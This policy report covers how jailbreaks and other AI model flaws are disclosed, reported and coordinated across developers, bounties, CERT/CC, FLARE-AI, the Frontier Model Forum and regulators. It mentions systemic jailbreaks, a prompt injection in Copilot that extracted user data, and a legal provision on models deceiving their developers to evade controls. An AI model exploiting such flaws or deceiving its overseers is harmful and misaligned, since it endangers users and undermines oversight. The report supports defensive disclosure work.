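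The boundary between the categories is not entirely clear. Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires a specific, feasible technical fix, yet Transluce includes universal jailbreaks, which developers say they cannot fully fix. The definition is consistent only if blocking the reported technique counts as a fix, which seems the sensible reading. The 60 days would then be the time allowed for a mitigation.

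Transluce's disclosure policy has several exceptions that matter for flaws nobody can fully fix. Transluce may withhold details that would do more harm than good, such as instructions for biological weapons, especially if the model's weights are public. It may also withhold some of the attack prompts to test later whether the developer fixed the general problem or only blocked the published examples. It may skip advance notice to companies that offer no safe harbour or have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. If Transluce has signed a non-disclosure agreement in return for special access to a system, the agreement may override the policy, in which case Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its rules.

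Transluce wrote the policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025. Under this requirement, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page, so it is following a standard it helped create.

The quality of case-by-case decisions depends on how independent the people making them are. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company they are assessing, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. Such an evaluator might be too willing to delay disclosing a damaging finding.

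### Agreements without an end date

The biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic have much stricter terms. OpenAI required participants in its GPT-5.5 programme to keep all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications confidential. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent.

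The case for confidentiality is serious. If a finder publishes a biological jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, someone could use it to get help with a weapon. The model's answers may also be dangerous, even if the jailbreak is blocked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that the confidentiality agreements never expire, and that a researcher who finds a jailbreak affecting several companies' models cannot tell whether the terms allow them to warn the other companies. They give no example of a company using its agreement to block such a warning, so this harm is a possibility inferred from the wording. They also cite online comments from people put off by the terms, which are weak evidence that skilled testers are staying away.

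Anthropic applies different rules elsewhere. In its general bug programme, it supports researchers' right to disclose publicly. When it finds bugs in other people's software, it sets the maintainer a deadline. It aims to take a finding to an outside coordinator if the maintainer has not replied within 15 days, and generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

Biological risks can justify more caution about disclosure than a bug in a mail server does. They might even justify withholding a jailbreak from the public after the developer has blocked it, because the same technique could still work on another company's model. But in that case the other company urgently needs to know about it.

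Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a set period has passed. It would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. These terms would preserve nearly all the protection against attackers. The companies would mainly lose control over when the public learns that their safeguards failed.

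### One jailbreak and two developers

Suppose that on 1 March a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from two developers, A and B. After hearing of it, each developer needs 19 days to build a filter that blocks it, roughly the time Anthropic needed for Fable 5. The table compares three ways of handling the report. Under the embargo, the researcher tells both developers at once.

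| Date | Non-disclosure agreement with A | 60-day embargo | Immediate publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Only A and the researcher know | A, B and the researcher know | Everyone knows, including attackers |
| 20 March | A's filter is running; B knows nothing and has no filter | Both filters are running | Both filters are running, after 19 days of open exposure |
| 30 April | No change unless A consents to disclosure | The public learns of the jailbreak, without the dangerous details | The public has known for 60 days |

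Immediate publication gives attackers 19 days with a working technique against both models. The non-disclosure agreement avoids this but leaves B exposed to anyone else who finds the jailbreak. If a criminal discovers it independently on 10 April, B's model is still open to attack, whereas under the embargo B would have had a filter for three weeks by then.

The embargo does better here largely because the researcher told both companies. If the researcher had told only A, B would have learned of the jailbreak with the public on 30 April and would have needed until 19 May to block it. Transluce's policy permits a warning to B but does not require one. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a central body to pass such reports on.

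If neither company can build a working filter, the researcher could still announce on 30 April that both models have a serious weakness, and customers could decide whether to keep using them. The prompt would have to stay secret for longer, perhaps indefinitely. Under the non-disclosure agreement, A could prevent even the announcement.

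## Who tells the other developers and the authorities?

In the embargo example above, developer B had a filter in time only because the researcher told both companies. A real jailbreak can affect many more companies. In March 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) began notifying AI companies about two jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of chatbots with almost identical wording. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight products affected by one jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and seven affected by the other.

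A flaw in one model can also reappear in dozens of services that other companies have built on it. Lauren McIlvenny works on threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC. In the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she says that people who find a flaw in one system are "not looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators" that might share it.

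### What happened when CERT/CC told seven companies

CERT/CC notified five companies of the two jailbreaks on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and the owner of Grok on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days, slightly more than its usual 45, and Grok's owner 17. Microsoft's Copilot is among the affected products, but Microsoft is not on the list of companies notified.

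Only DeepSeek's reply appears in the published note. The company called the first technique a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and is listed as "not affected" by it. According to the note, CERT/CC had received no statement from the other six companies. Yet its summary says that "various" vendors provided statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks. Some may have replied another way, but a customer reading the note cannot tell which products are now safer.

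CERT/CC had more success with a jailbreak that affected only ChatGPT. OpenAI mitigated it and thanked the finder, according to CERT/CC's note.

A coordinator can set a publication date but cannot make companies respond. CERT/CC may also give jailbreaks low priority, since it rated these two low in severity on their own. It did think the risk was higher because they affected so many systems.

### One form for many recipients

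Most finders do not report through a coordinator, and many AI researchers have never heard of one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Some belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and others to coordinators such as CERT/CC or to public databases of AI failures.

Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure. The forms ranged from seven fields, for OpenAI's security form, to 53, for MITRE's ATLAS. Longer forms did not always collect what developers needed. To reproduce a flaw in Claude, for example, Anthropic needs to know the version, the mode and whether the person used the website, the programming interface or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published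 the flaw or was about to, although recipients said this information was critical for deciding what to handle first.

Eight of the systems, including the security programmes of all three developers, had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A finder who wants everyone to know has to fill in several forms that ask for much the same information in different ways.

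The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Finders wanted a short form, and recipients wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting tool that came out of this work, is an attempt to satisfy both.

Suppose the researcher who found the jailbreak in A's and B's models uses FLARE-AI. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

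- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

A "yes" to the third question stops the normal submission and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. This researcher answers no, yes and no, so the form adds questions about malicious use and leaves out those about past harm. Six fields are compulsory, and the researcher can fill in up to 30. After the researcher selects the affected products, the tool suggests recipients and provides links to company policies that the flaw may violate.

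FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable file, which a recipient's software can sort and forward without anyone retyping it. The researcher can just download the file, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy. The researcher can also select recipients from a list that includes A, B, CERT/CC and dozens of other developers, agencies and databases, and the tool sends the file to each one selected.

Several likely recipients of reports, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, helped develop FLARE-AI, and some organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. Agreeing to receive a report does not commit an organisation to act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the tool but describe it as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to engage.

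There is also little evidence yet of FLARE-AI's effects. Security researchers tested the form by using prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints about unclear terms and missing "unknown" options led to changes. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, speeds up triage or improves coordination, and they have no figures on how quickly companies fix reported flaws.

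They acknowledge several risks. Attackers might target any place that collects information about unfixed flaws, and people could abuse the mass-sending function. Large companies will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems. Any list of reportable flaws also depends on contestable judgments about how AI should behave. Keeping no central copy removes the most obvious target, but each extra recipient is another place where details of an unfixed flaw could leak. Sending one report to dozens of places could also add to the flood of poor AI-written reports that companies already face.

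### Whether the flaw gets a public number

CERT/CC receives reports from FLARE-AI through VINCE, its case-handling system. CERT/CC staff and the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. McIlvenny points out that the reviewers can also issue CVE identifiers, which matter because many security teams look only for flaws that have one.

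CERT/CC does not always issue a CVE identifier for AI flaws. Its note on the two jailbreaks lists none. Spring and colleagues observed in 2020 that an earlier note, on a weakness shared by a broad class of machine-learning classifiers, had none either. Their thought experiment helps explain the difficulty. When a communications protocol has a flaw that no one can avoid while using it, the protocol gets a single identifier, which makes it clear that its designers have to fix it. A learning algorithm often has no equivalent owner. Spring and colleagues concluded that the written CVE rules of the time already allowed identifiers for such flaws, but that the usual assumptions about who must fix a numbered flaw would not hold.

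A particular trained model is an easier case, because it is fairly clearly a product with a maker. A jailbreak that works on eight companies' models is somewhere in between. Giving it a single identifier would show that the companies share a problem, but a separate identifier for each company would show who has to act on it.

AI products get CVE identifiers most readily for flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs. For example, Microsoft's CVE-2025-32711 covers a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker use planted instructions to extract a user's data. Longpre and colleagues counted only two CVE entries related to machine learning, citing records from 2020 and 2023. That count is far too low if it includes bugs in machine-learning software. Spring and colleagues had earlier cited one in Google's TensorFlow library, with an identifier from 2018. The CERT Coordination Center's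 list for early 2025 includes both a prompt injection that let attackers run code through PandasAI, a data-analysis tool, and coding errors in a machine-learning library.

### What developers tell each other

Developers could save finders much of this work by passing reports on themselves. The main arrangement for doing so belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in 2023. In March 2025, all its member companies signed an agreement to share information about the risks of advanced AI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

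- Vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

The agreement is voluntary. A member that learns of a jailbreak affecting a competitor has a protected way to report it, but the Forum has not described any duty to do so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards and testing models. Because the members are direct competitors, the Forum's lawyers and engineers also had to design the exchange to protect trade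 secrets and comply with antitrust law.

In February 2026, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their systems safer. It had also used the exchange to develop test data and guidance on prompts that could have legitimate or dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. But the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* doesn't give figures for how many flaws members shared, how many companies contributed or how long recipients took to respond. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had described how the agreement was implemented and used as unclear, and the Forum's update answered only part of that criticism. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want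 the Forum's members to publish how much they use the channel. A yearly count of shared jailbreaks, with the typical time to block them, would give attackers very little useful information.

The Forum comes closer than anything else to what Musser and colleagues asked for in Recommendation 2.1, a trusted place where organisations could describe attacks without publicity. Their recommendation was for organisations that deploy AI, which would include a bank or hospital using someone else's model, but the Forum's exchange has so far been limited to Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A bank that notices an attack on its chatbot cannot take part, and neither can three of the eight companies whose products appear in CERT/CC's jailbreak note (DeepSeek, Mistral and the owner of Grok). The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, but this would still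 leave out organisations that only use other companies' models.

### A proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle jailbreaks from the first report to publication. They model it on CERT/CC and give it four functions:

1. It would accept reports from users and outside researchers all year round, check who they are and bind them to narrower confidentiality terms than the current bounties use.
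2. It would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, with outside specialists checking whether apparently dangerous answers are real.
3. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also help developers share mitigations, for instance by hosting data for training classifiers.
4. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

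Neither CERT/CC nor FLARE-AI performs the second function. A shared team of biologists and other specialists could check a dangerous-looking answer once for all the affected developers. The third function would also help researchers whose confidentiality agreements make it unclear whether they can warn another company.

The clearinghouse would be hard to fund independently. Developers would pay the bounties, and perhaps much of the other cost, while it published figures that might embarrass them. The graders might become cautious if a large contributor could withdraw after a bad year. Multi-year commitments or public funding would reduce that risk, but someone would first have to agree to provide the money.

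Companies would also have to trust the clearinghouse with evidence that could be used against them. US efforts to protect critical infrastructure have run into a similar problem. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes a new government council for discussing threats that lacks its predecessor's liability protections. Errol Weiss, security chief at Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among health organisations, says companies had relied on those protections to talk candidly about vulnerabilities. AI developers might be just as reluctant to hand over a detailed record of their failures.

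Keeping so much material in one place is also dangerous. FLARE-AI avoids holding a central store of reports, but a clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks and hosts training data would need one. It would hold working prompts for several companies' models, including some that developers haven't yet blocked, and perhaps the dangerous answers as well. It could delete answers after grading and keep prompts on isolated machines, but researchers and developers would still need a way to get material in and out.

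Identity checks would make it harder to submit junk or use the process to obtain dangerous material, but they would also deter finders who fear retaliation. FLARE-AI allows anonymous reports. A clearinghouse could also accept an anonymous first notice if it contains no dangerous details, and check the finder's identity only before accepting the full prompt.

### What the law requires companies to report

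All of these arrangements are voluntary. The Forum's 2026 brief distinguishes them from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of any event that meets a set definition, usually because the law requires it. In the Forum's view, near misses and early warning signs mostly belong in voluntary channels, because a very broad duty to report would make serious incidents hard to pick out from minor ones. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty to report.

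That warning is plausible, but it comes from an organisation whose members would have to comply with the duties. The Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it has no involvement in mandatory reporting. If near misses stay in a private exchange that publishes no figures, regulators cannot know whether companies are sharing them.

The main laws leave most unexploited flaws to voluntary channels. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure,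 or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it does not by itself meet that definition.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. Most of the events it covers involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. However, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no one has been hurt, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This provision is about what a model does to its developer, so it would not normally cover a jailbreak that a user has found.

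FLARE-AI reports can go to government agencies, but the tool does not fill this gap in the law. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination, not legal compliance, and it does not format submissions for regulators such as the AI Office.

The US government has so far favoured voluntary sharing. In January 2025, CISA (2025), the federal cybersecurity agency, released a playbook on how its partners could share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including flaws that have not yet caused harm. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to circulate information about threats to AI security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies responsible for creating it are the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office.

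Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior CISA official described the plan for an AI information-sharing centre as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. Such a centre could accept reports of unexploited flaws, but creating it would not by itself oblige companies to submit them. A new organisation may not be necessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the centres that already serve particular industries. Those centres could reach some of the banks and hospitals that the Frontier Model Forum leaves out.
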